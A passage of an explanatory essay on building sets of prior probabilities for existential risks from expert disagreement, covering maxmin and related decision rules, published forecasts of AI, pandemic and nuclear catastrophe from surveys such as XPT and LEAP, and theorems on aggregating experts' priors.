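# Building Sets of Probabilities for Existential Risks from Expert Disagreement

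## What is a set of priors, and who needs one?

A set of priors, which philosophers and statisticians also call a credal set, is a collection of probability distributions that a decision maker treats as admissible, without singling out one as correct. In textbook decision theory, the decision maker gives each event a single probability and chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Sets of priors are an alternative for decisions under ambiguity, where the evidence does not fix a single probability.

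Existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects such as engineered pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), are natural candidates for a set of priors. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the probability, and expert estimates differ widely. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention could average the estimates, or it could keep them all and judge each policy by its result under the least favourable one. The second approach requires someone to decide which probabilities belong in the set, and the decision theory behind it offers little guidance on that choice.

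### Ellsberg's urns

The case for sets of priors goes back to *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961), which describes situations where many reasonable people knowingly violate the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) retells Ellsberg's simplest example. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B also holds 100 balls, each black or red, but the subject doesn't know how many of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. The typical subject doesn't care which colour to bet on, but prefers to bet on urn A for either colour. No single probability of drawing black from urn B is consistent with both preferences, because preferring A for black implies that the probability of black in B is below one half, preferring A for red implies the same for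 red, and the two would then add up to less than one.

In the better-known version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a single urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the reverse. Both preferences make sense if we consider every chance of blue that the description allows, from 0 to 2/3, and rate each bet by its lowest chance of winning. Red then scores 1/3 and blue 0, while "blue or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

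Researchers dispute how common the pattern is. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve report in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion* that experiments with Ellsberg's original set-up have generally confirmed the majority he predicted, while results from variants are less clear. Some theorists also suspect that subjects apply a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet may have rigged it. But in deciding what a government ought to do, how many people make the choice matters less than whether they stand by it after reflection, and Ellsberg thought they did. His subjects acted as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, but they did not expect the worst.

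The urns are a poor guide to existential risk because the experimenter's description determines the set of priors, and we have no comparable description of the next century. For example, the probability of drawing blue lies between 0 and 2/3 because the experimenter says that 60 marbles are blue or yellow.

### Two rules for choosing with a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler turned the reasoning about the urns into a general rule, maxmin expected utility. Write C for the set of priors and E_P for the expected value under a distribution P. The maxmin value of an option f is

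V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where u is the utility of the outcomes, and the decision maker takes the option with the highest V. The smallest and largest probabilities that the set gives to an event are its lower and upper probability. The alpha-maxmin rule softens the pessimism by bringing in the best case as well:

V(f) = α × min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max E_P[u(f)].

With α = 1 this is maxmin again, and with α = 0 only the best case counts. (Some works attach α to the best case, so their numbers read the other way round.)

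Theorists usually require C to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. If C starts with the experts' distributions, including all their weighted averages gives their convex hull. The hull contains probabilities that no expert holds, but these change nothing under either rule, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities and so its lowest and highest values each occur at some expert's distribution.

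Maxmin is one of several rules for making decisions with a set of probabilities. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several such rules on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%. Of the six gambles on offer, one pays 2.35 however the coin lands, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Maxmin selects the flat payment, because the other gamble's expected payoff falls to 2.28 in its worst case. A critic can fairly object to this choice, because at every probability between 28% and 70% some other gamble has a higher expected payoff than 2.35. E-admissibility, which keeps only options that are best under at least one probability in the set, therefore rejects the flat payment.

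### One decision and its threshold

A simple choice, whether to adopt a safeguard, shows how the set affects a decision. A catastrophe would cause a loss of L. The safeguard costs k, in the same units of utility, and cuts the probability of the catastrophe by a known fraction r, from p to (1 − r)p. The lower and upper probabilities of the catastrophe without the safeguard are p⁻ and p⁺.

Without the safeguard the expected result is −pL, and with it −k − (1 − r)pL. Both get worse as p rises, so both have their worst case at p⁺. Maxmin therefore favours paying exactly when

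−k − (1 − r)p⁺L > −p⁺L, which simplifies to p⁺ > k/(rL).

Under alpha-maxmin the same steps, with the best case of both options at p⁻, give

αp⁺ + (1 − α)p⁻ > k/(rL).

Suppose a safeguard costs 1, the catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the safeguard removes a tenth of the risk. The safeguard is then worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If the set runs from 0.1% to 5%, a maxmin chooser buys it, as does an alpha-maxmin chooser with any α above about 0.18. The maxmin choice depends only on the upper bound, so whoever sets that bound largely determines the decision. Here, a maxmin chooser acts exactly like an expected-utility maximiser who is certain that the probability is 5%.

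E-admissibility is less committal. It requires paying if p⁻ is above the threshold, forbids paying if p⁺ is below it, and permits either choice if the threshold lies between them, as is likely for disputed risks.

The formula holds only if the two options share a worst case. A laboratory programme that lowers the risk of natural pandemics but adds a risk of accidents may look worst under a distribution in which doing nothing looks fairly safe. The decision maker then has to work out each option's minimum separately and can't use a single threshold to choose between them.

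### What the theory leaves open

In their 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as a maxmin chooser with some set C. Several of the conditions are standard, such as that the person can rank any two options and does so transitively. The two distinctive conditions are that mixing both options with the same sure outcome never reverses a preference, and that someone indifferent between two options never ranks a mixture of them below either, since a mixture can serve as a hedge. The set is unique, provided the person is not indifferent between everything.

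The proof derives the set of priors, C, from a person's preferences. That suits an economist who wants to describe behaviour, but it does little for a minister who wants to know what range of probabilities to use for an engineered pandemic. The theorem presupposes that she can already rank every policy, and she wants the probabilities because she can't yet do that. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) point out that the Gilboa–Schmeidler model doesn't include the information a person has, so nothing in the model supports reading C as that information. In their own model, the information is a separate input, and the person's attitude to imprecision determines which priors she draws from it. But they also take that input as given, and say they have no theory of where it comes from.

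*Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity* (Ilut and Schneider, 2022) describes how applied economists treat the set of priors as an assumption of the model. They choose the set, often a small one, to match what people will pay for insurance against ambiguity. This method would be circular for existential risk. If the question is whether society spends too little on prevention, we can't use its current spending to decide how wide the set should be.

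An older tradition uses the set to represent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it through the statistician Peter Walley and the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce. Joyce's argument starts from two coins, one that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and one that has never been tossed. Assigning both a single probability of one half hides the difference in how much evidence supports it. A set can preserve that difference, with {0.5} for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second. Walley holds that when information is scarce, no amount of reasoning will identify a uniquely reasonable course of action. He also connects the set to behaviour. Troffaes explains that Walley interprets a lower expected value as the highest price a person would pay for a gamble. But a person with little information may decline both to buy and to sell at a given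 price, which Walley considers a proper response to the evidence.

Levi distinguishes beliefs that are hard to introspect from beliefs that are indeterminate because the evidence doesn't settle them. He also argues that a set of distributions represents a divided group better than any single distribution, which is close to using a set to represent disagreement among experts. According to Steele (2007), *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, the Ellsberg choices are permissible if the set represents indeterminate beliefs, and only then does Levi use security to choose between the options those beliefs leave open.

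On the evidential reading, a set can be wrong. It is too wide if it includes probabilities that the evidence excludes, and too narrow if it leaves out ones that the evidence allows. Anyone who wants to build a set from surveys or models and defend it to others needs this reading, but it is far from a complete method for building one. Nehring (2009) favours a separate account of beliefs in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, but concedes that even the decision maker will usually struggle to identify the range of her own reasonable beliefs, and that reasonableness seems to come in degrees while a set has a sharp boundary.

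### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian can do without a set of priors. They can give each expert i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, form the average p̄ = Σwᵢpᵢ, and pay for the safeguard when p̄ > k/(rL). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", and departures from it have drawbacks.

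The philosopher Adam Elga gave a well-known example of those drawbacks. You will be offered two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Together they guarantee a gain of 5, yet a maxmin chooser who admits every bias and considers each bet by itself refuses both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics found decision rules for sets that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga accepted the point in an erratum, but those rules have odd consequences elsewhere. A Bayesian can also reply to Joyce that the hundred tosses affect how little the next toss would change the probability, so someone who holds a single probability at a time can still take the weight of evidence into account.

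This answer gives no reason to act differently when experts disagree. Ilut and Schneider imagine climate models that disagree about whether the sea will rise by more than a foot by 2050, and a Bayesian who averages their probabilities to get one third. New research then leads all the models to give a probability of one third. The average is unchanged, so the Bayesian values insurance the same as before, even though the models now agree. The two camps mainly disagree about whether this is a defect. A Bayesian will say that the price should be the same because the odds are, while a defender of sets will say that a decision maker had good reason to be more cautious before the models agreed.

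Averaging has a technical flaw as well. Suppose one expert gives each of two disasters a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both think the disasters independent. The equal-weight average puts the chance of both happening at 5/18, whereas independence at the averaged odds would require 1/4. The experts agree on independence and their average denies it. (A convex hull contains that average, so it has the same blemish.)

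For the safeguard, the practical difference is that the average depends on how many experts give each estimate, while the upper probability does not. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 5%, the equal-weight average is 0.59%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the Bayesian does not pay for the safeguard. With five experts on each side, the average is 2.55% and the Bayesian pays. The upper probability is 5% in both cases. The Bayesian still has to choose which experts to include and how to weight them, but adding one expert to a large panel will usually shift the average only slightly, whereas it can move the upper bound all the way to that expert's estimate.

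### Four tests for any construction

A set of priors that represents evidence must respond to new evidence, and some sets cannot. Suppose a decision maker admits every probability of a catastrophe from 0 to 1 and updates each by Bayes' rule. Whatever she learns short of certainty, a prior of 0 stays at 0, a prior of 1 stays at 1, and the values between them again fill the whole interval. Her set therefore never changes, and under maxmin she pays for every safeguard with k < rL. Width alone is also an unreliable sign of ignorance, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other leave a wide interval even though they have added evidence.

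It is harder to judge how much the number of experts behind a view should matter. A range from the lowest estimate to the highest is the same whether one expert in ten dissents or five do. That may be right if a lone dissenter has seen something the others missed, but it seems careless if she has misread the question. Ignoring how many experts hold each view needs a justification, while counting them moves the method partway towards the Bayesian average.

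The result also depends on who is surveyed. If the organisers of the imaginary survey had not invited the expert who said 5%, the upper probability would have been 0.1% and the safeguard would have failed the maxmin test, even though nothing known about the catastrophe would have changed. Some dependence on the choice of respondents is reasonable, because knowledge of a subject ought to count, but dependence on who happened to be invited is harder to justify.

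The last test is whether the answers depend on how the questions are asked. If the same people give different numbers when an interviewer switches from percentages to odds, or from one best guess to a range, part of the set's width comes from the questionnaire. With a threshold of 1%, a change of wording that moves the highest answer from 0.8% to 1.2% is enough to reverse the decision.

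## How far apart are the published estimates?

Most of the probabilities that could go into a set of priors for existential risk come from a handful of surveys. Their organisers asked different people, in different years, about events ranging from an accident that kills fifty people to human extinction. Two estimates that look contradictory may be answers to different questions, so the definitions matter as much as the numbers.

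### The newest expert panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which consists of AI experts, 60 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophes, which the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines as events that kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is over 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War.

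The institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause such an event directly, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which fits the 2050 and 2100 figures, but the 2030 figure increases more than twelvefold.

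The experts also answered without any assumption about progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports their medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

The gap between the 2% and the 10% isn't disagreement, because the same panel gave both numbers, the first assuming slow AI progress and the second assuming rapid progress. Using them as the two ends of a set of priors means including one prior that treats slow progress as certain and another that treats rapid progress as certain. Someone who really can't put any probability on the pace of AI might accept that, and their set would be wide even if no experts disagreed. Most people would rule out certainty in either direction and end up with a narrower set.

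In an earlier wave, the panel's experts gave slow progress 28%. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel, pointed out that the institute had asked which scenario would match reality best, and the institute agreed to correct its wording. The 28% therefore includes futures that only resemble the slow scenario more than they resemble the others, so multiplying it by the 2% combines answers about slightly different things.

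The definition also leaves unclear when AI counts as the cause of a catastrophe. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some respondents argued in their written reasons that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and substantial. Two people who expect exactly the same future, including a pandemic engineered with a chatbot's help, could therefore give different answers about AI. The question about any cause avoids this problem, and it may be the better question for a government that mainly cares how many people die.

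The wave also included a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% probability, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public, so superforecasters don't give lower numbers than experts for every AI risk.

Medians also leave out how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LEAP's first results, uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation in the forecasts. That split makes most sense for quantities, such as next year's losses from cybercrime, where an expert can give a low, a middle and a high value. An expert who gives one probability for a yes-or-no event cannot show how firmly she holds it, so a set made of such answers contains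 only the disagreement between experts.

The institute now asks AI systems the same kind of question. On 10 September 2026, the median estimate from four leading language models was 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, it was 19%. The models' 2050 estimates ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). That range is narrow compared with the range of human estimates, but the models were probably trained on much the same text, including these surveys, so it would be a mistake to treat them as four independent experts.

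### The 2022 tournament

The baseline for this literature is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran over four months in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The institute could not pay participants for being right about 2100, but according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, where it presented the results, it tried out bonuses for those who both wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

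The tournament used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe and defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI, where the median superforecaster gave 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. For a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen, the median was 0.8% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. For one from nuclear war, it was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among experts.

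The ranking of the dangers depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They put the probability of extinction at 0.074% for nuclear war and about 0.01% for an engineered pathogen. A government relying on these same respondents would worry first about nuclear weapons if it built its set of probabilities around catastrophe, but about AI if it built the set around extinction.

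Over four months of discussion, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. This is some reason, though only a limited one, to keep both camps in a set of priors. A disagreement that came from a misread question or a missing fact should have shrunk once people had read each other's arguments, but people also hold on to opinions out of stubbornness. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up that recruited 22 people because they disagreed. One side put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%.

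The tournament and LEAP used nearly the same definition of an AI-caused catastrophe, but LEAP's experts thought it much less likely. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave it a 5% chance by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while LEAP's experts gave 2% and 5% in 2026. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the expert median fell from 20% to 10%, close to what superforecasters had said in 2022. The estimates fell even though AI became far more capable in between. The two panels had different members, so the drop may be due more to whom the institute recruited than to anything the experts learned. A set built from the 2022 panel has probabilities about twice as high as one built from the 2026 panel.

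### Spread inside the groups

Individual estimates differ far more than the medians do. The institute published the tournament's answers on the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates is about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding participants who answered exactly zero. Most of the 29 AI experts who answered were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, with two far below the rest. Fifteen specialists in existential risk agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

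Some of the contrast between groups comes from their size, because the range from the lowest answer to the highest can only grow as more people answer. A group of 88 superforecasters has more chances to include someone extreme than a group of 15 specialists. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles is a fairer comparison. It still covers several orders of magnitude for superforecasters, and on a logarithmic scale it is larger for AI than for nuclear war or natural hazards.

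Answers of zero are hard to interpret, because a participant who thinks extinction is impossible writes the same number as one who thinks it too unlikely to bother with. Zero also can't be shown on a logarithmic scale, so one plot of the data puts these answers at one in a quadrillion for lack of a better value. In a set of priors, the distinction between impossible and very unlikely matters because new evidence can raise even a tiny probability, but not a true zero.

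Most of the eleven orders of magnitude, though, lie in a range where differences can't affect a decision. The safeguard from the earlier example costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk of a loss of 1,000. Someone who puts that risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion would both think the safeguard a waste of money, and under maxmin neither answer affects the result once the set contains a higher one. Alpha-maxmin does use the lowest probability, but replacing one in a million with one in a trillion changes the score by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Decisions depend on the spread among the highest answers. If we pool superforecasters and experts and leave out seven zeros, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI by 2100 is roughly one in a million and the 95th is 37%. Some answers above the 95th percentile are close to 100%.

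Measured as a ratio, disagreement is greater about the near future. For extinction from AI by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. For 2050 the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio was 8. The spread among individual AI experts also narrowed at longer horizons, from about ten orders of magnitude for 2030. In percentage points, however, the gap between the medians grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100, and expected utility depends on points, not ratios. If only its benefits by 2030 counted, the safeguard would be worth 0.02 to the median AI expert and 0.0001 to the median superforecaster, so neither would spend 1 on it. Over the period to 2100 it would be worth 3 to the expert and 0.38 to the superforecaster, so only the expert would buy it, even though the ratio between their estimates is smaller.

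### Surveys that ask about something else

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, the full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The attendees had already decided to devote their careers to these risks, so their answers can't be taken to represent experts in general.

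Their question is also much broader than the tournament's, because it covers every cause and adds disempowerment, which the respondents understood in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and remarked that this might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of our values survive. So part of the gap between 5% and 95% comes from different interpretations of the question. The respondent who answered 95% may not have meant it as a probability of extinction, which matters to a decision maker who would use it as her upper probability.

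Surveys of AI researchers combine the same two outcomes. In the largest, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues gave a median of 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, whether or not the question set a limit of a hundred years. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that loss of control was the cause, although this describes a narrower event. A smaller survey in 2022 also found a median of 5%, for an "extremely bad" outcome once machines could do everything humans can. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That policy preference doesn't give us a probability to put in a set, because a researcher who puts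 the risk at 2% could favour a slowdown while another who puts it at 20% opposes one.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, with experts answering anonymously over three rounds and seeing each other's reasons between rounds. The researchers defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms, a far lower threshold than the tournament's. If organisations carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They gave the most severe, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21.5%. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

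A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold, and a financial loss can meet the definition without any deaths. Saeri and colleagues caution that the levels on their scale may not be equivalent, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also caution that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Adding the 24 figures together would double-count some harm because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

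The 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, which measures how precisely the sample estimates the panel's average. The interval would shrink if Saeri and colleagues recruited more experts, however strongly those experts disagreed, so its ends are unsuitable as the lower and upper probabilities of a set meant to represent that disagreement.

Saeri and colleagues also present one group's median as the estimate for all forecasters. They write in their introduction that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure is the AI experts' median. The superforecasters, who made up more than half of the participants, had a median of 0.38%.

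For pandemics, the most detailed recent study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). It surveyed 22 superforecasters and 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the risk, in 2028 alone, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test.

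Most respondents thought that benchmark was years away, but AI reached it in spring 2025. The higher figure, 1.5%, therefore describes the present, and a set built from the headline baseline of 0.3% would be out of date. Both figures are annual, which makes them look smaller than they are. At a constant rate, 0.3% a year becomes 3% over a decade, and 1.5% becomes 14%.

### Which numbers are rivals

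Rows in the table with the same letter concern the same event over essentially the same period, and their numbers are competing estimates if their conditions match. A gap between numbers in rows with different letters is not evidence of disagreement, because the events differ. "Catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Figures are medians unless marked otherwise.

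| | Event | Period | Group and date of survey | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI-caused catastrophe | to 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | slow AI progress | 2% |
| A | AI-caused catastrophe | to 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | none | 5% |
| A | AI-caused catastrophe | to 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | rapid AI progress | 10% |
| A | AI-caused catastrophe | to 2100 | four AI models, 2026 | none | 12.3% |
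| A | AI-caused catastrophe | to 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | none | 2.13% |
| A | AI-caused catastrophe | to 2100 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | none | 12% |
| B | Catastrophe from any cause | to 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | none | 10% |
| B | Catastrophe from any cause | to 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | rapid AI progress | 15% |
| B | Catastrophe from any cause | to 2100 | four AI models, 2026 | none | 19% |
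| B | Catastrophe from any cause | to 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | none | 9% |
| B | Catastrophe from any cause | to 2100 | XPT experts, 2022 | none | 20% |
| C | Extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | none | 0.38% |
| C | Extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | XPT AI experts, 2022 | none | 3% |
| C | Extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | XPT general public, 2022 | none | 2% |
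| D | Extinction from any cause | to 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | none | 1% |
| D | Extinction from any cause | to 2100 | XPT experts, 2022 | none | 6% |
| E | Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | to 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | none | 0.8% |
| E | Engineered-pathogen catastrophe | to 2100 | XPT experts, 2022 | none | 3% |
| F | Nuclear catastrophe | to 2100 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | none | 4% |
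| F | Nuclear catastrophe | to 2100 | XPT experts, 2022 | none | 8% |
| G | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | to 2100 | 59 existential-risk leaders, 2026 | none | 25% |
| H | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | no limit | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | none | 5% |
| I | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 272 experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | business as usual | 21.5% (mean) |
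| J | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 46 biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | none | 0.3% |
| J | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | 46 biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | AI reaches set benchmarks | 1.5% |
| K | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | none | 62% |
| K | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to 2050 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | none | 70% |

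If we ignore the definitions, estimates of AI risk run from 0.38% to 70%. Within group A, the unconditional medians run from about 2% to about 12%, all above the 1% threshold in the safeguard example. Group C runs from 0.38% to 3%, with estimates on both sides of that threshold. The format of the question also affects estimates within a group. In a test that accompanied the tournament, switching from percentages to odds with examples of rare events lowered the public's median estimate for extinction from 5% to one in 30 million.

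Estimates from different groups can be checked against each other when one event includes another, because the broader event must be at least as likely. Extinction from any cause, for instance, must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. But estimates from different people sometimes break this rule. In the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 and a 1.83% chance by 2050, which suggests about 1.5% by 2045. In a later study, which the institute ran with a nonprofit called the Open Nuclear Network, another group of superforecasters gave nuclear war only a 1% chance of killing more than 10 million people by 2045. A tenth of humanity is about eighty times as many people, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. The respondents differed, so no one need have contradicted themselves, but each member of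 a set of priors is a single probability distribution, and no distribution can contain both figures. Medians within a single survey can conflict in the same way, because the median answers to two questions may come from two people with incompatible views. Whoever builds the set has to take each respondent's answers together, or check that the combined numbers could all be true of one distribution.

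## Should every expert's probability be admitted?

The simplest way to turn expert disagreement into a set of priors is to admit everyone. The set is then the experts' convex hull. If expert i holds the probability distribution pᵢ, its members have the form

p = λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ, with each λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ adding up to 1.

A decision maker who admits every expert's probability doesn't have to judge which experts are more credible. This is attractive when some forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI near zero and others put it near one.

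A maxmin chooser can use the bare list of experts, because mixtures never change an option's worst case, but they do matter for E-admissibility. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%, and the loss would be 1,000. A government can do nothing, buy a small safeguard that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk, or buy a large one that costs 10 and removes half. Doing nothing is best if the probability is below 1%, the small safeguard is best between 1% and 2.25%, and the large one is best above that. With the bare list, E-admissibility rules out the small safeguard because neither expert ranks it first, whereas all three options are admissible if the set is the hull. The hull seems more sensible here, since a government that gives the pessimist a 30% chance of being right arrives at a probability of about 1.6% and has good reason to buy the small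 safeguard.

### The argument from unanimity

A good argument for staying inside the hull is that, under maxmin, adding any distribution outside it leads the decision-maker to overrule the experts on some choice where they all agree. Suppose the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, and a cautious minister adds 8% to her set. Someone offers her a safeguard that costs 6 and removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000, which is worth buying only if the probability is above 6%. Every expert would decline it, but she buys it.

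Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, develop this idea for a maxmin chooser who shares her experts' utility function. They start from a known result for a decision maker with a single probability p₀. She follows the experts whenever they all agree, whatever the utility function, exactly when p₀ is a weighted average of their probabilities. A maxmin chooser can instead allow a whole collection Λ of weightings, the weight set. If Vᵢ(f) is expert i's valuation of option f, her own valuation is

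V(f) = min over λ in Λ of ΣλᵢVᵢ(f).

Her set of priors then consists of the averages Σλᵢpᵢ with λ in Λ. If Λ contains a single weighting, she is a Bayesian who averages the experts' probabilities. If it contains every weighting, her set is the full convex hull of those probabilities.

Crès and colleagues show that a decision maker follows this rule, for some closed and convex Λ, exactly when she satisfies an axiom they call Expert Uncertainty Aversion:

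if Vᵢ(f) ≥ Σₖ αₖVᵢ(fₖ) for every expert i, then V(f) ≥ Σₖ αₖV(fₖ),

where the αₖ are non-negative and add up to 1. In words, if every expert values f at least as highly as some average of her valuations of other options, so does the decision maker. This is stronger than following unanimous rankings, and the extra strength matters when experts give ranges. If one expert says that an event is at least 50% likely and another says at most 50%, a decision maker could settle on exactly 50% without ever contradicting both. But neither expert was that sure, and Crès and colleagues find her confidence poorly justified.

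Hill (2012), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, derives the same rule from plain unanimity by looking for a general method that works whatever the experts report. His second axiom, weak independence, requires that the decision maker's valuation of an option depend only on the experts' valuations of that option. With at least three possible states of the world, the two axioms hold if and only if she uses a weight set. With only two states the result fails, because averaging the lowest and highest expert valuations also satisfies both axioms. In Hill's theorem, the weight set Λ must be the same for every possible set of reports, so a decision maker who drops an expert after seeing that his number is extreme violates one of the axioms.

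Neither theorem determines which weight set she should choose. In Hill's theorem, each rule corresponds to a unique Λ, but any closed and convex Λ satisfies the axioms. Crès and colleagues think Λ may reflect both what she knows about the experts' reliability and how much she dislikes uncertainty, so two people with the same information could reasonably choose different ones. Unanimity is therefore a reason to keep the set within the hull, but not to include the whole hull.

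Getting the whole hull takes a much stronger assumption. Alon and Gayer, in *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), study a society that uses maxmin and whose members each have their own utility function and a single probability distribution. They first use two axioms:

- Lottery Pareto: if everyone prefers f to g, and both depend only on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on, society prefers f.
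- Likelihood Pareto: if everyone thinks event E at least as likely as event F, society likes a bet on E at least as much as the same bet on F.

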